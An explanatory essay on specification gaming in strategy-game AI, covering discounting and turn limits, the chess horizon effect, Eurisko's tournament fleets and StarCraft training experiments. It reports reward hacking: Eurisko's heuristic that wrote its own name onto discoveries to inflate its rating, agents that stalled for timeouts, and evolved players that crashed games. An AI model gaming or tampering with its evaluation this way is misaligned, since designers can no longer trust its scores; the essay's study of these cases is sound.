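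When a task has no time limit but training episodes do, the common mistake is to treat the cut-off as the end of the task, so that all later rewards count as zero. In an empire game, the agent would learn that building a farm is useless in the last ten turns before each cut-off. The remedy is to add, at the cut-off, the agent's own estimate of the rewards that would have followed. With this change, an agent trained on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps. The estimate must be reasonably accurate, which may be hard to achieve for the late stages of a game that the agent has never played to the end. The experiments used simulated robots and small grid puzzles, but the mistake is in how training calculates value, so it can affect strategy games too.

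A time limit also affects what an agent encounters during training. *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that the time limit changed how often an untrained agent reached its goal, and that agents that reached it more often went on to learn better. The paper recommends tuning the limit as part of the training method instead of treating it as part of the task.

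### A discount factor is a hidden turn limit

Even without a cut-off, many training methods give less weight to later rewards. With a discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, a reward that arrives *k* turns from now counts for γ*ᵏ* times its face value. Suppose the agent's reward each turn is the gold it takes in minus the gold it spends. In a game that never ends, a farm is then worth

5(γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = 5γ/(1 − γ).

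| Discount factor | γ/(1 − γ) | Value of a farm | Build it for 50 gold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 45 | Never |
| 0.95 | 19 | 95 | Yes |
| 0.99 | 99 | 495 | Yes |

The second column gives a number of turns. If a game has a fixed chance of 1 − γ of ending after each turn, its average total reward equals the discounted reward in the endless game with discount factor γ. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) takes this identity from a standard textbook. The average number of further turns is γ/(1 − γ), and *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) gives the example of a factor of 0.95, or 19 periods. A factor of 0.9 leaves 9 turns on average. The farm needs more than 10, so its break-even factor is 10/11, or about 0.909.

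The effects of a real turn limit and a discount factor add up. With a discount factor of 0.95, a farm is worth building only if at least 15 turns remain, compared with 11 without discounting. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) concludes that long-lived engineering systems need a factor extremely close to 1. By the same reasoning, if the factor is treated as the chance that the game continues after each turn, it must be about 0.9991 for a 400-turn game to have a 70 percent chance of reaching its last turn. Treating the factor this way is exact only if the player's actions don't affect when the game ends. That is doubtful in a strategy game, where a player who neglects defence may be out by turn 50.

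The hidden limit from discounting also depends on rewards arriving during play. If the only reward is the treasury on a fixed last turn, discounting shrinks every plan's result by the same factor, so the ten-turn rule still holds. But with a discount factor of 0.9, a reward 200 turns away counts for less than a billionth of its value, so the agent may learn nothing from it.

Discounting can even keep an agent from a goal within its reach. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) gives an example with six positions in a row and a goal at one end, where the plan with the lowest discounted cost may never reach the goal. An agent that builds no farms for this kind of reason isn't exploiting a bad points table, and a better table might not help. When an agent neglects its economy, it is therefore worth checking the discount factor before concluding that the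 scoring is at fault.

### Running out the clock

A turn limit also creates a result that is neither a win nor a loss. Suppose a win scores 1, a loss −1, and a draw or timeout 0. A player who attacks wins with probability *p* and otherwise loses, so attacking is worth 2*p* − 1 on average. If the chance of winning is below one half, the player does better by hiding until time runs out. Some StarCraft agents learned to avoid defeat this way. If a timeout scores −0.5 instead, attacking is better whenever the chance of winning is above one quarter. If a timeout counts as a loss, the player gains nothing by hiding.

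Discounting gives a losing player another reason to stall, even in a game with no turn limit. With a discount factor of 0.99, delaying a loss by 100 turns reduces its weight from 1 to about 0.37. A reward for survival also encourages stalling. In Pardo and colleagues' experiments, one hopping robot trained without discounting or access to the clock learned to stay in place and collect the bonus for not falling over.

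Stalling is sometimes good play. A chess player who holds a bad position to a draw has earned the half point, because a draw is an accepted result in chess. But stalling is specification gaming when the designers wanted to see who could win and added the turn limit only so that matches would finish.

### The horizon effect in chess

A player can also have a limit that the game's rules do not set. The chess programs of the early 1970s searched sequences of moves to a fixed depth, measured in *ply* (one ply is a move by one side). They then scored the resulting positions, largely by counting the pieces. Anything a program could not detect when it scored a position had no effect on its choice of move. Berliner (1973) named the resulting error the horizon effect in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, and explained it at greater length in his doctoral thesis, *Chess as Problem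 Solving* (1974).

In one of his positions, given in modern notation in *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* (Friedel, 2020), a black pawn attacks White's bishop on a4. If the bishop retreats to b3, another pawn advances to c4 and traps it, so White will lose the bishop. Suppose White is a program that searches three ply and then follows up only captures, to avoid stopping in the middle of an exchange.

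The program, playing White, first considers the retreat. Black replies with the pawn move to c4, White plays anything, and the capture search finds that Black takes the bishop. The program then considers pushing its pawn to e5, where it attacks a knight. If Black takes the bishop, White takes the knight, so Black's best reply is to take the pawn. White now retreats the bishop to b3, which uses up the three ply. Black can still trap the bishop by moving the pawn to c4, but the capture search skips that move because it isn't a capture, so the program counts the bishop as safe. Losing a pawn scores better than losing a bishop, so the program pushes the pawn.

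Once Black has taken the pawn, the threat to the bishop is back within three ply. The program then gives up a rook for Black's bishop on d7, which delays the loss again. By the usual piece values, it has lost 1 point for the pawn and 2 for the exchange, and its own bishop, worth 3, will still be captured. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row and go from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

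He also described the opposite error, in which a program takes a small gain too early. In one endgame, White has a pawn close to promotion and can prepare its advance with two quiet bishop moves, after which Black cannot stop the pawn or even give up a knight for it. A three-ply search doesn't look that far ahead, so the program pushes the pawn at once and wins only the knight. It must then force checkmate with a bishop and a knight, which is difficult.

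Each delaying move and its reply push the loss back by two ply, so searching somewhat deeper does not reliably prevent the horizon effect. Chessprogramming wiki's *Horizon Effect* shows a position in which Black can block a bishop's attack on the queen with four pawns, one after another. Even an eight-ply search might score this as losing four pawns but saving the queen. Programmers have reduced the problem by searching further where a position is unsettled, for instance after a check.

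The horizon effect is a little like selling the granaries on the last turn, but a search horizon, unlike the last turn of a game, moves forward with every move, so the program runs into the loss it postponed. This is a blunder rather than specification gaming, because the program was counting pieces and ends up with fewer than it could have had. Faster computers and better search have made such blunders much rarer. In another of Friedel's positions, many programs of the early 1980s gave up four pawns to save a rook and turned a won game into a draw, whereas programs in 2020 needed a second or two to find a forced mate.

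## Case reports: Eurisko's tournament fleets and the lists of examples

Eurisko, a program created by Stanford University computer scientist Douglas Lenat, helped to win a wargame tournament with a lopsided fleet. Fleets that Lenat and Eurisko designed won in 1981 and again in 1982, and people who write about AI have retold the story ever since, often wrongly. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes the program and its fleets at length, and *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) adds details from an interview with Lenat.

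### Trillion Credit Squadron

The game, Trillion Credit Squadron, is part of Traveller, a science-fiction series published by Game Designers' Workshop. Each player gets a trillion credits to design and build a fleet of spaceships. Each ship has about 50 parameters to set, such as its weapons, armour, engines, fuel and computer, and these choices interact. For example, more armour protects a ship but makes it heavier and less agile, and so easier to hit.

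According to collins355, in *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981*, a thread on a Traveller forum, the fleet as a whole also had to be able to jump a set distance between stars, and ships with at least a tenth of the fleet's fuel capacity had to be able to refuel from a gas giant. The number of pilots was also limited, to 200 according to the thread and to 100 according to *Note to Self* (2025), a post on a wargaming blog. The lower figure fits Lenat's account better, since he wrote that he brought 96 ships out of a legal maximum of 100.

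In battle, each side put some ships in a front line and held the rest in reserve. Every round, the players chose targets, rolled dice to see which weapons hit, and looked up the damage in tables. The ships manoeuvred little. Lenat called most battles "tactically trivial", because the designs of the two fleets decided the outcome.

The 1981 tournament took place at the Origins games convention in San Mateo, California. It had six knockout rounds, and the winner of each battle started the next one with a fully repaired fleet. Lenat had never played the game or seen anyone play it. He wrote that the victory made Eurisko the ranking player in the United States, but *Note to Self* lists two other national tournaments that year, with different winners and no play-off between them.

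### How Eurisko designed a fleet

Eurisko worked with heuristics, or rules of thumb. It stored every concept as a record with named fields, whether the concept was a weapon, a type of battle or a heuristic. One field, called Worth, held a rating of the concept's usefulness, up to about 1,000. Because heuristics were records like any other, one heuristic could examine or change another, or create a new one.

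Lenat entered 146 concepts describing the game and a starting fleet of twenty large ships, each with some small weapons and one huge gun. Most human entrants brought similar fleets, and the game's designers had concluded from a linear programming model that about twenty giant ships were best. Linear programming finds the best plan when costs and benefits add up in proportion, as they did for the farmers and soldiers. Some of the rules that Eurisko exploited had effects that changed in jumps, which may be why the designers' model missed them.

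Eurisko altered the starting fleet, discarded variants that broke the rules and pitted the others against each other in simulated battles that each took 2 to 30 minutes. After a battle, it looked for differences between the two fleets and proposed several general design rules, each of which would have favoured the winner. It checked these against earlier battles. If more than one survived, it built new fleets that each followed one design rule and broke the others, and had them fight. When A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, it kept all the design rules involved but lowered their Worth, and tried a very different fleet next.

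The alterations were random at first, but the rules that Eurisko learned soon guided them. It learned that more ships, smaller ships and thicker armour were better. The Worth of energy guns fell from 500 to 100, because a ship with enough armour was immune to them. Eurisko's most general lesson was to choose a value just short of the extreme, such as 96 ships out of 100. According to Johnson, Eurisko simulated about 10,000 battles.

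Lenat did a good deal of the work himself. Each morning he went through the night's results, deleted heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60 percent of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40 percent, and wrote that neither could have won alone. By his account, the program came up with all the innovative designs but did not always recognise their value. His companion paper, *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (1983), gives the example of a fighter that could carry itself into battle and so needed no carrier. Eurisko found it more or less by accident and undervalued it. The 60/40 split is Lenat's own impression, and it would be hard to improve on without a record of who proposed what.

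### The fleet of 1981

The publisher's magazine printed the winning fleet, and players later copied the ships' design codes onto the internet. In *HG Starships*, a 1995 mailing-list discussion by Munn, Clark and colleagues, one player posted the codes from a separate file, while Clark described the fleet from the magazine itself. The two accounts agree on the numbers and sizes of the ships.

| Class | Ships | Tons | Agility | Armour code | Main weapon | Apparent role |
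|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | 75 | 11,100 | 2 | J | Many small missile batteries | Front line |
| Garter | 4 | 12,000 | 4 | B | Missiles | Refuelling the fleet |
| Cisor | 4 | 19,980 | 0 | E | Meson gun | Destroying large ships |
| Queller | 3 | 19,600 | 0 | B | Very large particle accelerator | Destroying small, agile ships |
| Wasp | 7 | 1,000 | 6 | J | Missiles | Being almost impossible to hit |
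| Bee | 3 | 99 | 0 | A | Small missile launchers | Unclear |

In the armour codes, letters continue the scale after 9, so A stands for 10, B for 11 and J for 18 or 19, depending on whether the scale includes the letter I. All but seven of the ships were hollowed-out asteroids, which were cheap to build.

About 80 percent of the money went on a single class of ship, roughly as the budget arithmetic would suggest. The fleet included the Garters at least partly because of the refuelling condition, much as the housing limit led to the inclusion of soldiers in an army of farmers. The listed prices total 1.23 trillion credits, which is over the budget, so they are presumably for ships built singly. A 20 percent discount for building in quantity would reduce the total to 0.98 trillion.

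Lenat described a typical battle against about twenty big ships. In the first exchange of fire, Eurisko lost about 15 ships and sank 5, which left it with 81 ships against 15. After the next exchange it was 70 against 11, and after two more it was 46 against 1. Each enemy ship sank about 14 times as many ships in the first exchange as each of Eurisko's did, but the enemy still lost. Lanchester's square law also predicts a win for Eurisko on these figures, with fighting strengths of 480 to 300.

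### Which rules made it win

*Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications* (Housman, 1982) lists the faults that tournament organiser Doug Housman saw in the rules after the 1981 season. In his words, the "Rocks" had won instead of the shiny "Star Destroyers". Several of the faults closely match the design of Eurisko's fleet: missiles cost and weighed nothing, launchers never ran out, and huge guns lost their power too quickly under fire to be worth their price.

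Another fault concerned batteries, or groups of weapons that fire together. Each hit removed a whole battery if the ship had several of that weapon, but only reduced the battery's strength by one step if the ship had just one. Designers therefore bought single batteries of weapons they never meant to use. Each ship of the main class had one laser battery of strength 3 and one energy-gun battery of strength 4. Rancke, one of the players in the 1995 discussion, thought the rules also let the defender choose which weapon a hit affected. In that case, the two batteries could absorb seven hits before the ship lost any missiles. Lenat confirms that the lasers were there to absorb damage.

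Eurisko also exploited the rule for crew losses. A hit on the crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten, from 370 to 100 for example. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first such hit killed one person and still left enough crew to run the ship. None of the crew sizes in the 1981 list is 101, so this trick may belong to another design, though the list's entry for the Cisor class is missing.

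The idea for the unhittable ship came from a simulated battle in which one side had only a lifeboat left and the enemy failed to hit it round after round. The rules let ships withdraw, repair themselves and return, so if Eurisko was losing, it could leave one such ship in the front line, repair all the others behind it and in effect start the battle again. Even if it had only a 10 percent chance of getting ahead each time, it would have a 90 percent chance of getting ahead at least once in 22 fresh starts. Long games were a general problem that year, and Housman mentions one that had reached 550 rounds without a result.

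In the final, Lenat explained this plan to his opponent, who did a few calculations and gave up. The second opponent had already resigned without firing, and later opponents resigned in the first or second round of combat. Apparently only the first of the six battles was fought to the end. Most of the evidence for the fleet's strength therefore comes from Eurisko's own simulations and from opponents who expected to lose.

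### New rules, new fleet

The organisers changed the rules for 1982. They banned repairs, which made the unhittable ship almost useless, and outlawed the self-carrying fighter. They also slowed swaps between the front line and the reserve, because Eurisko's fleet had used warships as fuel tenders and swapped them with damaged ships. Lenat told Johnson that the final rules came out only a week or so before the tournament. That would have been too little time to start from scratch, but Eurisko's more general heuristics still applied, and its new fleet won again.

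Most of the ships in the second fleet were very fast and had no armour. They still carried no large weapons, even though the new rules had made these much cheaper. Some others had massive firepower and practically no defence, and their presence led the opponent in the final to resign without firing a shot.

The new rules also created loopholes. A damaged ship could reduce the agility of the whole fleet, so one design fired on itself when damaged and sank. In 1983, Lenat mentioned only "a ship" that did this and did not say whether it ever happened in a tournament battle, though popular versions of the story make it a policy of the entire fleet. Housman's draft had proposed letting players abandon damaged ships, which would then no longer count. With such a rule, a player could probably have kept the fleet agile without sinking anything.

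According to Lenat, as reported by Johnson, the organisers then asked him not to compete again and said they would discontinue the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983. He did not enter. In his 1983 paper, revised in October 1982, Lenat was still looking forward to the next contest and to a ban on the detachable fuel tanks his ships had used.

### Armoured or defenceless?

Popular lists of AI misbehaviour call Eurisko's winning ships stationary and defenceless. Lenat said something similar to the *New Yorker* in 2009. The Hacker News commenter jonoff noticed that the *New Yorker* article contradicts Johnson's. Johnson describes ships slowed by heavy armour, while the *New Yorker* article describes an "astronomical number" of small ships with powerful weapons and "absolutely no defense and no mobility".

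The later version is wrong about the 1981 fleet's armour. According to Lenat's papers, Johnson's report and the surviving design codes, the main class was heavily armoured. It was slow but not stationary, with an agility of 2. The 1982 ships did lack armour, but they were fast. The 2009 description fits neither fleet and seems to combine the slowness of the first with the second's lack of armour.

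The early sources also disagree in places. Lenat wrote that the unhittable ship had "no offense whatsoever", and he described the lifeboat that inspired it as unarmoured. But the Wasp in the published list has as much armour as the main class and a strong missile battery. The final design may have differed from the lifeboat, or Lenat may have simplified. There is less to compare for 1982, because *Note to Self* records an unsuccessful search for the ship list. petedavies, a Traveller player who tried to collect everything about the two tournaments, also found that much of the information was missing.

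### Loopholes and good play

Eurisko had found "unrealistic loopholes" in a model of space combat, and Lenat did not think it had learned much about naval design. He was content with the loopholes because he wanted to win the tournament.

Some evidence suggests that the winning fleet was simply good play. Lenat reports that a similar, less extreme fleet took second place in 1981. A player in the forum thread *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!* adds that this runner-up also had many small ships but lacked an unhittable one. Its owner probably designed it by hand, in which case a human who knew the game well had found much the same answer. The winning fleet would then be a strong strategy that most entrants had overlooked, not one that only a program without common sense could have thought of. However, *Note to Self* describes the fleets that won the other two national tournaments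 that year as conventional, so the idea had not spread far.

Nothing in the rules or purpose of the game suggests that a player must build twenty big ships instead of 96 smaller ones. But adding a 101st crew member clearly defeats the purpose of the rule on crew hits, because a crew hit is supposed to hurt and the extra member makes the first one harmless.

The detachable fuel tanks fall in between. Hagler, another player in the 1995 discussion, pointed out that no ship in the fleet could jump between stars without them. An enemy could shoot off the tanks, withdraw and wait 30 days for the fleet to run out of fuel. This was not a weakness in the tournament, because each battle was separate and the organisers restored the winner's fleet afterwards. As with the granaries sold on the last turn, whether the tanks were specification gaming depends on the purpose of the contest. They were if the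 organisers wanted to find the best navy, but not if they wanted the best fleet for a single battle.

Players still argue about this. One participant in the forum thread called the design "rules lawyering" and preferred opponents who respect the spirit of a rule. Another replied that a program has only the rules to define that spirit. The reply is a fair defense of Eurisko but less so of Lenat, who read the results every morning and could have rejected any design he thought was against the spirit of the game.

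### The heuristic that credited itself

Eurisko also produced a much clearer case of gaming inside its own program. One of the first heuristics it created quickly reached a Worth of nearly 999, the maximum. Lenat was excited but could not see what the heuristic did so well. When he monitored it, he found that whenever Eurisko made a new conjecture of high Worth, this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers.

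Lenat wanted heuristics that led to good discoveries, and Worth was a proxy for this. The heuristic raised its Worth without discovering anything by changing the records Eurisko used for evaluation, so this was also tampering. Lenat found it hard to prevent because heuristics could access all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he might add. He eventually set aside a small part of the code that the rest of the system could not modify.

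Johnson wrote that the heuristic had, in effect, "learned how to cheat", though it did not need to understand cheating to do so. Eurisko produced many heuristics and favoured those with high Worth, so one that happened to write its own name in the right place would end up ranked highest. The designer's intention is also fairly clear, because the same person built the program, set its goal and judged the result, and he regarded this behaviour as a bug.

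### From single cases to lists

Both Eurisko stories are in a list of examples kept since 2018 by Victoria Krakovna, who co-wrote DeepMind's post on specification gaming. In her announcement, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, she explains that she merged several existing collections, invites readers to submit more, and restricts the list to behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". The entry on the self-crediting heuristic agrees with what Lenat and Johnson wrote, but the entry on the fleets describes stationary and defenceless ships, a detail Lenat's papers contradict.

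Another strategy-game entry, from a 2008 paper by Christoph Salge and colleagues, describes evolved players that crashed the game. Simulated evolution could favour this if crashed games don't count as losses. Suppose each program plays ten games, and the experimenter discards the programs with the most losses. A program that would normally lose six games, but crashes the game in four of those, records only two losses and survives ahead of a better player that lost three. If ordinary moves cause the crash, this is specification gaming rather than tampering.

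A single well-documented case, such as the self-crediting heuristic that Lenat labelled H59, is enough to show that a program can interfere with its own evaluation. But a list of such cases can't show how common they are, because nobody submits an agent that scored well by doing what its designers wanted. A hundred entries might come from a thousand projects or from a million. Collectors also prefer striking stories, and the fleet entry suggests that a striking version can displace an accurate one.

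Single cases are also weak evidence about causes. Luck is an unlikely explanation for Eurisko's success, because a player with an even chance in every battle would win two six-round tournaments in a row only once in 4,096 attempts. But the heuristics, the battle simulator, Lenat's daily selection or the game's exploitable rules might each account for most of the result. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and Brown stressed how much the successes of Eurisko and its predecessor AM, which explored mathematics, depended on the way the programs represented concepts.

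Other researchers wanted experiments. Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a success for its interesting behaviour but a "methodological failure" because nobody had run follow-up studies to find out what caused its successes and failures. In *Discovery Systems* (1987), Haase wrote that researchers usually abandoned AI projects after a handful of examples, and credited Lenat with at least trying to explain AM's problems. For the fleets, an informative experiment would have given a simple random search the same simulator and computing time as Eurisko, which had used 1,300 hours by 1982. If the random search had found a similar fleet, Eurisko's success would have come from the simulator and the rules of the game. Outsiders could not run this comparison with Eurisko itself because its code did not become public until Lenat's death in 2023, as Alex_Altair, Swimmer963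 and cubefox note in a LessWrong article.

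## Training experiments: StarCraft agents rewarded for score or for winning

Researchers can use training experiments to answer questions that remain open in the Eurisko story, because they can change the reward, or one part of the training, and keep the rest the same. Some of the best documented experiments use StarCraft II, a computer game in which workers gather minerals and gas that the player spends on buildings, more workers and an army. The game has many types of fighting unit, each strong against some types and weak against others, and both players give orders at the same time. A player wins by destroying all the opponent's buildings.

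### Two rewards and no wins

Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) trained *StarCraft II* agents under two rewards. Their agents are far weaker than later ones, but the comparison is unusually direct. One reward, which they called "the real reward that we care about", was given only at the end of the game: 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss.

The other reward was the change in the Blizzard score, which players see at the end of a match. The score adds up the player's unspent resources, completed upgrades, and units and buildings, including those under construction. If a player spends 50 minerals on a worker, the score stays the same because the worker is also worth 50 points. Mining raises the score, and losing a unit or building lowers it. Destroying an enemy base adds nothing, because the score counts only what the player owns.

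The agents played against the easiest built-in opponent on a single map, and a game that reached 30 minutes counted as a tie. Vinyals and colleagues tried three neural network designs and trained each one 100 times with randomly chosen settings. Each run lasted 600 million steps, or nearly seven years of play at the game's fast speed. No agent learned to win even one game under either reward.

The most successful agent rewarded for winning played as the Terrans, a faction whose buildings can fly. It avoided constant defeat by moving its buildings out of the enemy's reach until time ran out, which earned a reward of 0 instead of −1. Most of the agents rewarded for score kept their first workers mining and built nothing else.

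### Gaming or weak learning

The score explains why an agent might never attack, since attacking earns no points and puts units at risk, but it doesn't explain why the agents built no more workers. Buying a worker leaves the score unchanged, and the worker then raises it by mining, so by the payback rule a player in a 30-minute game should buy plenty of them early on. These agents could have scored higher by playing more sensibly, which suggests that they learned poorly.

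The same paper has stronger evidence for this in its mini-games, which are short tasks with their own rewards. One rewarded agents for collecting minerals and gas, and another for building marines, which are basic Terran soldiers. The figures for the trained networks are averages from their best runs.

| Player | Resources collected | Marines built |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 12 | Fewer than 1 |
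| Best of many untrained networks | 2,318 | 8 |
| Atari-net | 3,356 | Fewer than 1 |
| FullyConv | 3,978 | 3 |
| FullyConv LSTM | 3,351 | 6 |
| Novice human | 6,880 | 138 |
| Professional human | 7,566 | 133 |

Only the best FullyConv agent learned to raise its income by building workers and sending them to mine. The marine task rewarded exactly what the researchers wanted, but the trained agents still built fewer marines than the best untrained network.

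One likely cause is that an inexperienced agent that tries something new usually pulls a worker away from the minerals, which loses points immediately, while the benefits of a larger economy come later. Each training update counted the actual rewards from at most 40 actions, about 13 seconds of play, and relied on the agent's own estimate of later rewards. Vinyals and colleagues did not test whether counting rewards over more actions would have helped.

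The flying buildings are closer to gaming, because the time limit turned a hopeless position into a tie. But a tie was also the best result available to an agent that could not win. DeepMind's later program AlphaStar trained with the same values for a win, a draw and a loss, and it learned to attack and win, so the reward did not have to lead to hiding. The 2017 comparison does isolate the effect of the reward on weak learners. With the same game and networks, one reward led to hiding and the other to mining.

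*On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* (2018) offers better evidence of a conflict between score and victory, because its agents were able to win. The paper reports that the Blizzard score and the win rate sometimes failed to rise together, especially against easy opponents. An agent focused on improving its score could ignore a chance to attack the enemy base and miss its best opportunity to win. Rewarding only the game's result worked about as well as a handcrafted reward against easy opponents, but relatively poorly against a hard one.

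### How self-play narrows

AlphaStar learned largely through *self-play*, in which a program trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. Self-play provides an opponent of the right strength at every stage, but the program can end up cycling through the same strategies. In the earlier game of archers, spearmen and cavalry, a program training against a copy that brings archers learns to bring cavalry. The next version learns to bring spearmen, and the one after that returns to archers. The fourth version is then no better than the first, even though each version beats the one before it.

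Self-play can also lead agents to rely on a few types of unit. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a post accompanying the research paper, explains that some strategies are easier to improve than others, so simple reinforcement learning concentrates on those. For example, an agent might win 60 percent of its games with ground units it has practised using, but only 20 percent when it first tries aircraft. Practice would raise that to 70 percent, but the early games with aircraft earn less reward on average, so training steers the agent back to ground units before it learns to use aircraft well. In self-play its opponents stop building aircraft too, and it may forget how to defend against them.

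The agent in this example is rewarded for winning, which is exactly what the designers want. It still builds a lopsided army because it never learns enough about the alternative.

### Human games and a league of opponents

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, addressed the problem of unpractised strategies by starting from human games. AlphaStar first learned to predict players' actions from 971,000 recorded games, which gave it some skill with every unit. It then trained to win, with a penalty for straying too far from this imitation of human play. In some games, the main agents also earned extra reward, on top of the reward for winning, for following a build order (the sequence of a player's first 20 buildings and units) taken from a human game.

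To deal with cycles, they trained a *league* of agents that played against one another. It had one main agent for each of the game's three factions and nine exploiter agents, three of which looked for weaknesses in the current main agents and six for weaknesses in the whole league. Even an exploiter that was weak in general could force the main agents to learn a defence if it found a strange attack that beat them. The league periodically saved frozen copies of its agents as permanent opponents, and it had almost 900 such players after 44 days.

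The choice of opponents mattered as well. If one opponent out of a hundred beats an agent every time, this costs the agent only one percentage point of its average win rate, so it has little reason to find an answer. Vinyals and colleagues therefore chose difficult opponents more often. If *w* is the agent's win rate against an opponent, the chance of meeting that opponent is proportional to

(1 − *w*)ᵖ,

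where a larger *p* puts more weight on the hardest ones. With *p* = 2 and three opponents that the agent beats 100, 50 and 10 percent of the time, the weights are 0, 0.25 and 0.81. The agent never plays the first, plays the second in about 24 percent of its games and the third in about 76 percent. Main agents spent half of their games on such matches and 35 percent on ordinary self-play. The rest were mostly against past exploiters and old versions that they could no longer beat.

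Vinyals and colleagues counted cycles in the finished league, meaning trios of agents in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, each in at least 70 percent of games. About 3 million cycles included an exploiter, while only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents. There are more possible trios with an exploiter than without one, but that can hardly explain a 15,000-fold difference. The exploiters also tried out different mixtures of units much faster than the main agents did.

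*TStarBot-X* went further to create variety. It first trained separate agents on human games that featured particular units or strategies, then used them in the league. According to *TStarBot-X* (2020), this efficiently produced a range of units and strategies among the league's agents. Each agent could still specialise, because the variety was across the league as a whole.

### What happened when parts were missing

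Vinyals and colleagues trained versions of AlphaStar without some of its parts to find out which ones mattered. They used one map, one faction and shorter training, and rated the agents on a scale where a bot that never acts has 0 points, the game's "very easy" bot has 418 and its "elite" bot has 603.

| Use of human games | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, no reinforcement learning | 936 |
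| Imitation first, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for straying from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with reward for following human build orders | 1,540 |

Without human games, the agent was much weaker than the very easy bot, even though it had not been trained on a misleading points table. Bad play is therefore poor evidence of a bad reward. Conversely, a reward that departs from the goal of winning can still help agents win. Agents rewarded for copying human build orders (last row) became better at winning, presumably because the reward kept them practising strategies they would otherwise have dropped.

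The choice of opponents made a smaller difference to strength. Pure self-play reached 1,519 points, compared with 1,540 for a mixture of self-play and matches against difficult past opponents. But the self-play agent forgot much more, averaging a 46 percent win rate against the past version it did worst against, compared with 71 percent for the mixture. Playing uniformly against all past versions prevented most of the forgetting, with a 69 percent win rate on the same measure, but reached only 1,143 points. Starting from the mixture, adding exploiters that targeted the main agents raised the rating to 1,693, and adding exploiters that targeted the whole league raised it to 1,824.

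The reward for winning stayed the same throughout these experiments, so they isolate the effects of other parts of the training. They are good evidence that human games and varied opponents made AlphaStar stronger and harder to exploit. The evidence about lopsided armies is only indirect, because an agent can have a low rating for many reasons.

### Stalkers and surplus workers

In December 2018, an earlier version of AlphaStar than the one described in the 2019 paper played two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, and won all ten games. Spectators remember these matches for AlphaStar's armies of mostly Stalkers, a ranged unit that can learn to teleport short distances, and for its bases with more workers than most professionals would build.

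Both memories are broadly accurate. Irpan (2019), a machine learning researcher who analysed the matches, wrote that AlphaStar built workers constantly and made many Stalkers, with a few other units in support. The Team Liquid website's match report, *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), also mentions too many workers on the minerals. But the professionals faced several agents, and one of them favoured Disruptors, a unit that fires slow explosive shots, and sometimes damaged its own army with them. DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), says that the program beat TLO with a wide variety of units. So although AlphaStar favoured Stalkers in some games, the system as a whole did not come to rely on a single unit.

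Some of the lopsidedness in the agents' armies may have been deliberate. To encourage variety, DeepMind gave the agents in this early league different objectives, which could include building more of a particular unit.

Humans usually answer Stalkers with Immortals, a sturdier unit that beats them. In the fourth game against MaNa, AlphaStar wore down his Immortals with Stalkers that attacked and teleported away at the right moments. Irpan thought that heavy use of Stalkers might only work with such superhuman control. This is plausible because a damaged Stalker that escapes can fight again, so precise control gets more out of each Stalker for the same resources. The best unit for AlphaStar to build may therefore have been a poor choice for a human.

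AlphaStar won within the rules, so its reliance on fast, precise control was gaming only if the match was meant to compare strategic judgement. It averaged about 280 actions per minute to MaNa's 390, but spectators noticed bursts of 900 or even 1,500. DeepMind attributed the wins to better decisions rather than speed, but acknowledged that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either human opponent's.

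MaNa won a later exhibition game against a new agent that had to move a camera around the map as a human does. The agent again relied on Stalkers, and he beat it with careful scouting and a strong army of Immortals, the usual counter to Stalkers. One game against an agent with only seven days of training isn't enough to tell how much the camera mattered.

Irpan suggested stricter speed limits to test whether the agent relied too heavily on unit control. The 2019 version had such limits as well as a camera, and it still reached Grandmaster, the game's top league, with all three factions. In the simplified experiments, halving the speed limit lowered the rating only from 1,540 to 1,536, but removing the limit lowered it to 1,392. Vinyals and colleagues thought that an agent without a limit might spend more of its training refining small-scale tactics and less learning varied strategies.

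The surplus workers are harder to judge. They delay a player's second base, but they also make up for losses when the enemy raids the first. Irpan considered this reasonable. To settle the question, someone would have to train or force an otherwise identical agent to build fewer. The reward gives no reason to suspect gaming, since workers could increase it only by helping the agent win. Oddly, the 2017 agents built too few workers even though their score would have rewarded more, while AlphaStar may have built too many.

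### Newer experiments

Two recent projects trained agents on Generals.io, an online game in which players spread over a grid, gather armies and try to capture the enemy general. *Artificial Generals Intelligence* (2025) first trained agents by self-play, rewarding them only for the result. They soon spent most of their time gathering troops and attacking, and experienced players could fend off these attacks. The paper then added a reward for having more land, soldiers and castles than the opponent. The reward was potential-based, so gaining an advantage and then losing it earned nothing overall. The new agent was more careful and won 71.9 percent of its games against the old one.

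The reckless attacks of 2025 were probably a stage of learning that more training, or a better method, could overcome, although they look like the result of rewarding only wins. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a later agent reached superhuman play with the result as its only reward, even though its self-play games averaged about 730 turns. The project also compared agents trained with and without the extra reward, using four training runs for each. The agents with the extra reward led by 150 rating points after 24 hours and by 90 after 48 hours. The final agent trained on about ten times as much play as the agents in this comparison. This second comparison isolates the effect of the reward, but the comparison between the 2025 and 2026 projects is only suggestive because they differ in more than training time.

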